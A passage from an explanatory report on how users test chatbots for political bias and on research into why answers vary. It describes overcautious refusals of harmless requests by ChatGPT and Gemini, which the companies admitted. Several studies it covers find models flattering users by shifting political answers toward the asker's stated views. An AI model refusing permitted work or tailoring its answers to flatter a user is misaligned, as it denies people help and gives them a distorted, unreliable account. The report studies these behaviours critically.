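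Columbia Journalism Review describes a smaller set of interviews at Northwestern University, in which 20 people described using AI platforms as less biased than going directly to news publishers. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of the conservative Media Research Center, suggested that the trust Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues found may show that users don't recognise slant. It had already concluded from its own research that chatbots are severely biased. Someone who believed chatbots were fair could take the same trust as evidence of users' good judgement.

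Most research on perceived bias concerns subjects other than politics, especially gender, race and culture. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about gender bias in ChatGPT. Non-binary and transgender participants noticed condescending and stereotypical responses, and women noticed emotional and traditional portrayals. Men saw a lack of diversity but had fewer concerns. Participants wanted the developers to add more real-life experiences of different genders to the training data, which suggests they thought the bias came at least partly from the data. They also wanted ChatGPT to behave differently, by asking clarifying questions and answering in equal depth for every gender.

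In *AI Ethics and Social Norms*, Veisi, Englert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 111 people and interviewed 38 experts about ChatGPT's ethics more broadly. They too identified bias in how developers collect data as a major concern, along with a lack of transparency. The field is young, and Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) found only 15 papers that met their criteria for a review of research on how people perceive bias and related problems in language models.

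These studies can't show which explanation of political slant is most popular. Their samples are small, and someone who blames training data for a chatbot's gender stereotypes may still blame its owner for its political slant.

### What polls ask

Few polls directly measure how many people expect political bias. In one exception, from April 2024, Elon University asked 1,020 American adults whether AI systems' answers about politics and public policy are "mostly fair to" or "mostly biased against the views and experiences of" various groups (Rainie and Husser, 2024, *AI & Politics '24*).

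Nearly two thirds of respondents weren't sure whether the answers were biased. Twenty-three percent thought they were biased against Republicans, and 18 percent thought they were biased against Democrats. Thirty-six percent of Republicans saw bias against Republicans, compared with 15 percent of Democrats. But Republicans were also more likely to see bias against Democrats, by 23 percent to 14 percent, so part of their suspicion seems to have been a general distrust of AI.

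More recent polls are harder to interpret. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, about half of voters in a Rainey Center poll in the spring of 2026 believed that AI tools are biased, and 40 percent of that half, or roughly one voter in five, thought the bias was liberal. The newsletter does not give the wording of the question or a breakdown by party.

In a June 2026 Center Square poll of 2,585 people, 57 percent of voters said they trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events (Beecher Local, *Poll*, 2026). The question combines accuracy and bias, so someone who thinks chatbots are neutral but often wrong would give the same answer as someone who thinks they are accurate but slanted.

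Polls about AI in general don't measure what users believe about the source of chatbot bias. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Axios reports a similar pattern in its annual poll on corporate reputations, where OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

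Republicans are less suspicious than Democrats in polls about AI companies, but they were more suspicious in the Elon poll on chatbots' political answers. That poll is more than two years old, and Republicans may have come to trust chatbots' answers more since then, as they have come to trust OpenAI more.

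## The political questions people ask and the answers they share

Polls can measure how many people suspect chatbots of bias, but researchers use collections of real conversations to find out what people type. Politics is rare in most of these collections.

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Zu used a language model to read the users' messages and counted a conversation as political if at least one message concerned government or public power.

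| Collection | Source | Conversations | Political | Political conversations in which the user states a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | A free ChatGPT service | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | A site for comparing models | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | Links that users made public | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% |

The definition of "political" is broad enough to include a question about how a welfare benefit works. Human coders checked 3,000 messages and rejected 23 percent of those the model had marked as political, so the shares are more likely to be too high than too low. Elections and voting account for 4.8 percent of WildChat's political conversations, or about one in 630 of all its conversations.

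Zu sorted 248,935 political messages by purpose. Users asked for information or an explanation in 64.7 percent of them, for help with writing in 13.0 percent, and for the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document in 11.8 percent. They expressed an opinion or argued a point in only 9.4 percent.

Zu has no category for testing the chatbot. Dana's abortion question would probably count as a request for information and her poems as writing, so the figures can't show how common personal probes are. They give a rough upper limit, since political probes can't be more common than political conversations.

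These low shares are compatible with Hall's estimate that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT political questions. Someone who asks one political question in a hundred counts fully in Hall's estimate but adds very little to Zu's. The number of people asking may also be large. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and 42 percent of those users said they used them to search for information.

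### Who is in the collections

None of the three collections is a random sample of chatbot users, and Zu warns against treating them as one. WildChat's users found a free service on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and agreed that their conversations might be published, so people with private questions may have gone elsewhere. LMSYS-Chat's users visited a site built for comparing models, so they may have been more interested than most people in testing them. Their conversations all date from April to August 2023.

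ShareChat includes only conversations for which the user created a public link that the researchers later found. Zu suggests that people share conversations that are interesting, useful to others or expressive of who they are, which would explain why politics is five or six times as common there. Even after Zu adjusted for differences in model, language, length, topic and purpose, political conversations in ShareChat were 16.9 percentage points more likely than those in WildChat to include a stated position. People who learn about chatbots' politics from social media therefore see an unusually political and opinionated selection of conversations.

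When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, the share of American conversations in WildChat that were political rose by 3.9 percentage points, and users became more likely to state a position. People may also test chatbots for political bias more often around such events, though Zu did not look for these tests.

The probes people have made public fall into six kinds. Dana used three of them: she asked for an opinion, made a paired request and demanded a ranking. Other users make requests they expect the chatbot to refuse, ask about facts they expect it to censor, or ask questions they already know the answer to.

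### Asking for an opinion

The most direct test is to ask a chatbot what it thinks. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2022) asked it how it felt about the estate tax, and ChatGPT replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinion. When the lab asked for a poem about the estate tax instead, ChatGPT wrote five stanzas. The lab's writer saw the disclaimer as a restriction on what ChatGPT could express, and the poem as a way around it.

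Many users take whatever a chatbot writes without its disclaimer to be its real view. But the request that removes the disclaimer also shapes the answer. For example, asking for a poem about a tax encourages the model to pick a side, because it is hard to write a good poem that weighs both. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model has no single underlying ideology, only patterns of answers that depend on the role and instructions it is given.

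In April 2023, Brookings researchers removed the disclaimers differently, by telling ChatGPT to consider only facts and to answer each statement with "Support" or "Not support". They also tried the opposite of each statement in a new chat. On abortion rights, single-payer health care and higher taxes on the rich, ChatGPT's answers were consistent and left-leaning. But it answered "Not support" both to the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the statement that it would be bad policy.

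A user who tried only the first statement would conclude that ChatGPT opposed a basic income, and one who tried only the second would conclude the opposite. Brookings called such pairs inconsistent, but they may not be, because the instruction asked whether the facts supported each statement, and "Not support" could mean that the facts don't settle the matter. Either way, a single answer doesn't reveal a view, and a user can find this out by trying the other statement.

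### Paired requests and the Trump poem

A paired request gives the user a second answer to compare with the first. If a chatbot is merely cautious about politicians, it should be equally cautious about both politicians in the pair. This is why asking for poems about Trump and Biden was such an effective test in early 2023, and why so many people repeated it.

In each test, ChatGPT wrote a poem about Biden and refused to write one about Trump, but its reasons for refusing varied. In the exchange described in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), it claimed that it was not programmed to produce "partisan, biased or political" content. It told AllSides that admiring certain individuals was inappropriate. A user posted both replies on OpenAI's forum, under the title *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, and the refusal mentioned hate speech and people involved in "divisive or harmful actions". The Fox News host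 Laura Ingraham showed her viewers a refusal, quoted by The Daily Beast, in which ChatGPT said it could not have opinions about "any specific person". The reply printed in Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* offered an objective poem about Trump's legacy instead.

These reasons can't all be right. If ChatGPT couldn't have opinions about any specific person, for example, it shouldn't have praised Biden either. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of why it refused. The refusals themselves are much better evidence, because different people got them using different wording. Some asked for a poem "admiring" the politician, and others asked for one "praising" him or describing his "positive attributes".

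On the day the tweet went viral, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that the company was working to make the default settings more neutral and that this was "harder than it sounds". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) conceded that many complaints about biased answers had been valid and that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have accepted. The company published part of its guidelines for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, including an instruction not to favour any political group. It described any remaining biases as "bugs, not features" and promised the raters clearer instructions about controversial figures.

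By early May, ChatGPT no longer gave the refusal that Brookings had confirmed in April. The new instructions may have been the reason, but OpenAI was changing it in many ways at the time.

The episode showed that ChatGPT treated these two men unequally for at least several weeks, but not that it treated Republicans in general worse than Democrats, because Trump and Biden differ in much more than party. Comparing pairs of senators or governors would have tested the broader claim better, though the results would have been less striking in a tweet.

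### Requests likely to be refused

Some people make a single request they expect the chatbot to turn down, and take a refusal as proof that it suppresses a viewpoint. Alex Epstein, a writer who defends fossil fuels, asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph argument that using more of them would increase human happiness. He tweeted a screenshot of the exchange, and Fox News reporters then checked it themselves.

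A chatbot's refusal to argue for using more fossil fuel is weak evidence of bias unless the user also asks it to argue for using less. If it refuses both requests, it is avoiding the subject rather than taking a side. Brookings also found that small changes to a prompt could produce very different replies, so a single refusal may be due to the wording of the request rather than its politics.

Some users argue back. After reading about the Trump poem, one member of OpenAI's forum repeated the test, got the same refusal, challenged ChatGPT about it and described the exchange in a thread also called *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*. Arguing changes the test, because a chatbot that changes its answer may have corrected a mistake or may simply be agreeing with an annoyed user. Rewording the request in a new chat gives a result that is easier to interpret.

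### Forced rankings and the Missouri letters

A user who doesn't want a balanced answer can demand a ranking. On June 23, 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism alone. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Trump last, and the group concluded that these three were biased against him. Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to rank anyone.

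The prompt doesn't say how to compare presidents on antisemitism, and the answer depends on that. Gemini marked Trump down for his remark about "very fine people" after the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville. DeepSeek gave him credit for condemning antisemitism after the same rally. MRC Free Speech America stressed his policies toward Israel. It also complained that ChatGPT and Meta AI had ranked Biden first, although the Anti-Defamation League counted 2,026 antisemitic incidents in 2020 and 9,354 in 2024. Ranking the presidents by their statements, their policies toward Israel, or the number of incidents during their terms could produce three different lists.

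The group's best evidence was Meta AI's explanations for its ranking, rather than the ranking itself. Meta AI put Biden first while stating that its search results contained no direct information about his stance. It put Trump last partly because he had threatened Harvard University's tax exemption over antisemitism, which it treated as overreach. That is a strange reason to rank a president as the worst on antisemitism. The reasoning in this reply was bad, but one example isn't enough to establish that Meta AI reasons worse about Republicans than about Democrats.

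The Missouri attorney general then sent letters to four of the companies on July 9. His office's press release called the ranking "a straightforward historical question". Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, countered that no question about the best president has an objective answer. That is slightly too strong, because presidents can be ranked objectively on a stated measure, such as the number of incidents, although the prompt didn't name one.

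In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) argued that the company might be deceiving customers in breach of Missouri's consumer protection law and might lose its federal immunity as a neutral publisher. He demanded all documents on the training data, weighting and design that had led the chatbot to rank Trump unfavourably, and asked Microsoft to contact his office if a reply would take more than 30 days.

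At least one news organisation, JTA, tried the prompt. Its article *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that ChatGPT mentioned Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. These details help to explain the low ranking, but the article does not report where ChatGPT ranked him.

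Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond. Two legal scholars told Platformer that the companies were in a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago argued that a state can't threaten a consumer protection case to change how a chatbot ranks a president. The relevant precedent is *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association. Evelyn Douek of Stanford said the demand could still be effective, because embarrassing internal messages would be useful to Bailey even if he never won a case. Any replies from the companies do not appear to be public.

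Bailey's evidence showed that three popular chatbots had ranked Trump last in one test, but not that the ranking was false, that the chatbots would repeat it, or that anyone had designed them to produce it.

In July, MRC researchers restricted the answers further, asking seven chatbots to say in one word whether each of 25 past and present leaders was good (NewsBusters, *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*, 2025). ChatGPT answered "No" for Trump, Stalin and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, but "complex" for Mao Zedong. NewsBusters concluded that the chatbots rated Trump as badly as the most brutal dictators, or worse.

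A single word can't support that conclusion, because ChatGPT was not comparing the leaders with each other and "complex" is not necessarily a higher mark than "No". A chatbot also could not do much to avoid criticism. When Claude, Copilot and Gemini mostly hedged, NewsBusters suggested that they were trying to protect themselves from accusations of bias. The test did have one advantage over a single ranking, since with 25 leaders a reader can see whether a chatbot treats one group of them differently. The clearest result of this kind concerned DeepSeek.

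### Censored facts and DeepSeek

When DeepSeek's app became popular outside China in January 2025, users and reporters asked it what had happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it declined to answer. Many people got the same result and concluded that the chatbot was censoring facts for the Chinese government.

This inference is stronger than most, because users know roughly what a full answer would contain and which government would want to suppress it. In the NewsBusters test, DeepSeek called most leaders "controversial", "complex" or "subjective", and refused to discuss only Mao and China's current president, Xi Jinping. The list also included Stalin and Vladimir Putin, so a general reluctance to judge authoritarian rulers is a poor explanation for the refusals.

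OpenAI treated the refusal to praise Trump as a fault, but DeepSeek had little reason to treat its own refusals that way, given China's rules for chatbots. The public tests showed that the app avoided certain subjects, but not which part of the system was responsible or whether DeepSeek would slant its answers on subjects that matter less to the Chinese government. DeepSeek ranked Trump first on antisemitism that year, so a user who wants to know how it treats American politicians has to ask about them.

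### Known answers and Gemini's images

Users can most easily judge an answer when they already know what it should be. In February 2024, people asked Google's Gemini for pictures of historical figures. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that social media users began pointing out on February 21 that Gemini showed figures such as America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* describes other results, including racially diverse Nazis. The technology newsletter Stratechery noted that Gemini seemed to refuse all requests for images of white men.

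The fault did not appear every time. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson published the pictures Gemini produced on February 21 when asked for the Founding Fathers. They showed almost entirely white men in white wigs. Random variation could explain the difference, or Google may already have begun to change the software. Robertson's result shows that not every user got pictures like the earlier ones, but it does not mean that the earlier ones were fake.

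Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people within days. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, thanked users for their feedback and admitted that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Raghavan gave. Google had tuned Gemini to show a wide range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become "way more cautious" than the company intended and refused harmless requests.

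Platformer reported more specifically that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to add diversity before it made the pictures, and that this rewriting also caused the refusals. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note reviewed by NPR (2024) that the responses had "shown bias" and promised better evaluations before future launches.

Users established more in the Gemini episode than in the other three. A single picture of a Black Founding Father is plainly wrong, and Google confirmed and explained the fault. Critics, including Musk, also called the company "woke", but the pictures are weaker evidence for that. Although they came from a clumsy attempt at diversity, which reflects a value judgement, they can't show whether Gemini's written answers about taxes or abortion favour a party.

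Sometimes the answer a user treats as known is disputed. NewsBusters' *Meta, Google, Microsoft, More* (2025) took Jerusalem as the known answer to a question about Israel's capital. Of six chatbots, only Grok named the city without qualification, and NewsBusters accused the others of dodging a simple question. But other countries dispute Jerusalem's status, so the qualification was accurate. To show that it was also biased, NewsBusters would have had to find that the chatbots named other disputed capitals without a similar qualification.

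Politicians can check a chatbot's answers against their own records, which they know well. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes the experience of Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature. ChatGPT and Gemini had only basic information about him and missed his focus on small businesses. He published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots later connected his personal history to his policies.

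The chatbots' answers about Lloyd changed after he edited his website, which suggests that they had previously had too little information about him. A supporter who saw the first answers might have suspected bias against him or his party. Candidates can also improve what chatbots say about them without making the chatbots fairer, since a rival with no time to write a web page would still get a thin description.

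### What happens to a shared answer

Most of these episodes spread through screenshots, which usually show one request and one reply. A screenshot may leave out the model version, whether the chatbot had searched the web, and earlier messages, including any that told it how to behave. A public link to a conversation preserves more, including the sources if the app displays them, but people still choose which conversations to share, and they have little reason to share an even-handed answer.

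Sharing also lets other people check a result. The poem test spread from Twitter to AllSides, Fox News and OpenAI's forum, and people in each place repeated it. They could do this because the test was short and its exact wording hardly mattered. To repeat a ranking or a request for pictures, people need the exact prompt and the date, and Robertson gave both.

MRC Free Speech America also published its prompt, the date and the six chatbots' names. It noted that it had not used DeepSeek's web search, although four of the other chatbots could draw on search results. A difference between DeepSeek and ChatGPT could therefore have come from the web pages that ChatGPT found.

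In his letter to Microsoft, sent 16 days after the test, Attorney General Bailey named Copilot as one of the three chatbots that "rated President Donald Trump dead last" and legally demanded that the company explain the ranking. But the only source he cited for the test, an article by MRC Free Speech America, reports that Copilot refused to answer.

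## Why the same question gets different answers

Copilot refused to rank the presidents on June 23, 2025, but it might have ranked them for another user that day, or for the same user a week later. A chatbot's reply to a political question depends on chance, on the wording, format and language of the question, on what the user has already revealed, on the operator's instructions and on the model version. Any of these could have changed the reply to Dana's question about abortion.

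### Chance

Because the software samples each word at random, Dana could get a different reply just by asking again. Multiple-choice answers usually stay the same, though. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 divisive survey questions to six models four times each, and in most cases a model picked the same option every time. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models each question five times and found that multiple-choice answers were generally consistent, while free-text answers varied more.

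Dana asked for free text, but chance would rarely have decided whether she got an opinion. GPT-5.5 nearly always gave one to a user who had revealed nothing, while the other five systems almost never did. Chance can matter more for other users. After Timoneda's scripted user expressed strongly conservative views, some of GPT-5.5's answers favoured legal abortion, some favoured restrictions and some took a middle position, even though the user's messages were the same in all 50 conversations. Part of this spread may come from the script, because the user pressed twice for a more direct answer and the figures pool all three replies.

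### Wording, format and language

People on opposite sides of a dispute often use different words for the same thing. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used such words to write pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question asked whether the United Kingdom should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second replaced that phrase with "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation".

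The researchers placed each answer on a five-point scale and counted a reversal when the answers to the two versions fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. This happened in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for three closed commercial ones. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9 percent of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9 percent.

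The paired terms are not synonyms, since "unprovoked" makes a claim about how the war began. Some of the reversals may be reasonable responses to different claims. Still, users often choose between such terms without noticing. Dana's wording was plain, but someone else might ask whether the law should protect unborn children, or whether it should protect reproductive freedom, and think of either wording as normal.

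Questions that contain a whole assumption had a larger effect than loaded terms, averaging 1.14 points on the scale compared with 0.74. One of them was "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" This asks the model to explain a claim, not to judge it, so an answer that accepts the claim is weak evidence of the model's position.

The answer format can also change a model's position. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the open-weight models' multiple-choice and free-text answers on matched items and found that they fell on the same side of the scale in only 70.6 percent of cases. Loaded terms also caused more reversals in multiple choice (24.0 percent) than in free text (9.8 percent). On about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country, these models tended to agree with statements from both sides. A user who asks "Do you agree that...?" can therefore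 get a yes to each of two rival claims, much as Brookings got "Not support" twice on a basic income.

Users can also get a chatbot to take a side by refusing to accept a balanced answer. When Timoneda's users with a stated view asked whether Catalonia should be independent, DeepSeek took a position in 19 percent of its first replies and in 95 percent after the user pressed once. Mistral's model took a position in 1 percent of its first replies, 13 percent after one press, and 61 percent after two. Dana read the chatbot's paragraph on abortion and moved on, but a user who pressed the same app further might have gotten an opinion from it.

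The language of a question can change whether a chatbot answers and what it says. Timoneda cites research by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. In earlier work with Christina Walker, Timoneda found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave significantly different answers about abortion in Polish and in Swedish. The likely cause is that texts in each language reflect the debates of the countries where people speak it, which remains true even though those models are now old.

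### Telling the chatbot who is asking

Dana said nothing about her politics. Törnberg and Schimmel tested what happens when a user does mention theirs, using 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used three sets of questions designed for people. The first was the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements include one that abortion should always be illegal unless the woman's life is in danger. The others were 25 questions from Pew Research Center's Political Typology and 1,540 from its American Trends Panel, for which the researchers had the answers of real Democrats and Republicans.

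For each panel question, they measured whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects what share of answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into the other. Suppose a model always picks option 1, while half of Democrats pick option 1 and half pick option 2. Half of the model's answers would have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5 before rescaling.

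All six models leaned left on all three instruments when given no information about the asker. The researchers then took the 500 panel questions that most divided the parties and began each with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Who the asker claimed to be | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
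| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative label lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and put all six models closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six crossed to the right of centre with the conservative label. The progressive label raised the share by only 10 to 17 points. Measured by distance, the average move to the right was 8.0 times as large as the move to the left.

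Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models infer a left-leaning auditor when users don't identify themselves. On this reading, the progressive label adds little to what a model already assumes. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most divisive questions. The models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time for an unidentified asker, 87 percent for a progressive and 19 percent for a conservative.

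A ceiling effect could produce the same asymmetry. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of questions can rise by at most 30 points but fall by 70 or more. At the midpoint of each range, the progressive label produced about half of the possible shift and the conservative label about 60 percent, a small difference. The distance measure has a similar limit, because a model that always picks one option can never reach zero distance from a group whose members disagree.

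The researchers acknowledge the ceiling explanation, and one of their results fits it. The models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right under the conservative label, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six models. The researchers use this result to reject a separate idea, that training has made models resist conservative cues. It doesn't help decide between the ceiling and imagined auditor explanations, since both predict it.

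The label may also work partly as an instruction, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is close to a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some, but not all, of the shift.

A smaller test in the same paper provides the strongest evidence against the imagined-auditor explanation. The researchers told the models that the asker was an ordinary American, a student doing homework for a civics class, or a retiree filling in a mailed survey. These descriptions moved the answers by at most 0.035 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the lean were mainly a response to an imagined left-leaning academic, describing the asker as a retiree should have removed much of it. The models also placed the unidentified asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative),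 almost exactly in the middle. When they named the option the asker supposedly wanted to hear, they may simply have named the answer they were about to give.

The experiment therefore clearly shows that a declared conservative gets different answers, but not that undeclared users get left-leaning ones because of what the model infers about them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, who put short biographies before survey questions, also found that political labels affected answers much more than other personal details. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, while race, gender, age and education had little effect.

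### What the user said earlier

Timoneda's scripted users revealed their politics by talking about the topic over seven messages, not by naming their party, since few people introduce themselves that way. The strongly conservative user called abortion murder and promised to vote only for candidates who would ban it. The strongly liberal user wanted abortion to be legal, "full stop". Others were moderate or undecided, and some conversations skipped this part. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?", pressed twice for a direct answer, and asked the chatbot to guess their ideology.

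The experiment covered six systems and five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. It included 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity, for a total of 7,500. Two language models classified the answers and agreed 93.9 percent of the time.

Timoneda separates engagement, which is whether a system takes a position at all, from stance, which is the position it takes. Either can depend on the user, and combining them gives five types of policy:

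- An engager answers most users and shifts toward their views.
- A fixed-position system answers most users and tells them all the same thing.
- An abstainer takes no position with almost anyone.
- A selective abstainer answers some groups of users much more often than others.
- A conditional engager usually refuses, but shifts toward the user when it does answer.

The table shows how the systems behaved on the two contested topics. On the 0-to-10 abortion scale, higher numbers mean fewer legal restrictions, and the range spans the averages for the different types of user.

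| System | Refusals on abortion | Range of positions on abortion | Policy on abortion | Policy on Catalan independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Engager | Engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Few answers, mostly moderate | Selective abstainer | Abstainer |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | Conditional engager | Selective abstainer |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conditional engager | Engager |
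| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conditional engager | Conditional engager |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | Abstainer | Abstainer |

GPT-5.5 typically told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged out to a compromise. If one user of each kind posted a screenshot, both would be accurate, but readers who didn't know about the earlier messages would probably conclude that somebody had faked one or that the chatbot answers at random.

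GPT-5.5's first answers averaged 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing. Strong liberals therefore moved the average by about 1.6 points and strong conservatives by about 2.0, a much smaller difference than the eightfold one Törnberg and Schimmel measured. The two studies used different models, questions and scales. But GPT-5.5 started close enough to the middle of this scale to move in either direction, so we would expect shifts this similar if a ceiling caused much of the earlier asymmetry.

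Claude treated users unequally in a less visible way, which they could not have discovered from their own chats. It took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. It would almost certainly not have taken a position when answering Dana, but there is a fair chance it would have for a colleague who had just called abortion murder.

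The positions of the conditional engagers are less certain, because only a minority of their replies took one. These systems can also look more neutral in a screenshot of a refusal than in the full conversation. Before DeepSeek declined to say whether abortion should be legal, it had already replied to the user's opinions. The judges scored its replies to the users' closing summaries at 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

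All six systems shifted toward the user's view on pineapple pizza, so even those that hold back on abortion can do so. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly the same answer to strong sceptics as to people who accept the scientific evidence. Gemma avoided taking a position in almost half of its answers to sceptics. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok's answers averaged 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 for strong sceptics. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly.

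A user's opinions on one topic can also affect a chatbot's answers on another. At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. When the user strongly opposed abortion, Grok answered with only "Yes" in 35 percent of the replies in which it took a position. It never gave that answer to supporters of abortion rights. No other system's answers on guns varied with the user's politics in this way. The test made this effect likely because the user had just asked Grok to guess their ideology.

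A user's stated opinion and political label can affect the same model differently. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models either a description of the user's political group or a first-person opinion, and asked them to comment on a news item. Llama 3.3 was the most affected by opinions but among the least affected by group descriptions. Kimi K2.5 shifted strongly toward the group's politics but moved away from a stated opinion. Someone who tests for flattery only by claiming to be a Republican could therefore miss it in a model that flatters people who express Republican opinions.

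Shifts caused by a group description may also be harder to spot. Judges found that 18 percent of answers ignored trade-offs when the model had no information about the user, 30 percent when it was given the user's group, and 38 percent when it was given an opinion.

### What the chatbot remembers

A chatbot's memory can affect its answers even if users never state their politics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a study in which models inferred participants' political views from their earlier interactions, and participants tended to rate those guesses as somewhat or very accurate.

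In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) studied ChatGPT's memory using GPT-4o and three new accounts. They gave one account typical Republican views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, and another the opposite views. The third account had memory switched off. They also entered the same views in custom instructions, a setting where users can tell ChatGPT about themselves. Then, in new chats, they asked eight questions on other topics.

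The researchers had difficulty getting ChatGPT to save an opinion. When they repeated their statements ten times, it saved nothing. It saved the Democratic user's support for abortion rights after eight messages of discussion, then saved support for gun control immediately. It argued against the Republican user's opposition to diversity programmes for 20 messages, and saved that view only when the researchers told it to. Users can hardly predict what such a system will save about them, though they can look at the saved memories.

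Some of the answers differed in obviously political ways. When asked for three things that would improve America, ChatGPT gave the user with Republican custom instructions suggestions that included securing the border and finishing physical barriers where needed. Its suggestions for the user with Democratic instructions included introducing automatic voter registration and ending gerrymandering. The answers about how climate change affects the world were much the same.

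The researchers also compared vocabulary using Jaccard similarity, the number of different words two answers share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. The answers with Democratic custom instructions were most like those of the account with no stated views, with a similarity of 0.32. The researchers take this as a sign that ChatGPT leans left by default. But if the measure captured politics well, the two sets of Republican answers, from memory and from custom instructions, should have been more alike. Their similarity was only 0.23, slightly less than that between Republican and Democratic answers.

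Chance could explain some of these differences. The researchers asked most questions only once per condition, and the same account received mostly different news articles when they asked on two different days. The Princeton study of the 2026 midterms repeated its questions for this reason, and found only a small shift toward the user's party. The border and voter registration answers are hard to explain by chance alone, but they came from instructions the user had deliberately entered. Memory might have changed the answer Dana got about abortion if she had discussed the subject with the chatbot before, though probably by less than those examples suggest.

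### System prompts and new releases

Fu and colleagues used system prompts to give five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona accounted for 11 to 25 percent of the variation in the models' positions, but at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how much a user's identity or opinion changed those positions. An operator who writes a more conservative system prompt may therefore shift the answers everyone gets without changing how much the chatbot adjusts them to each user.

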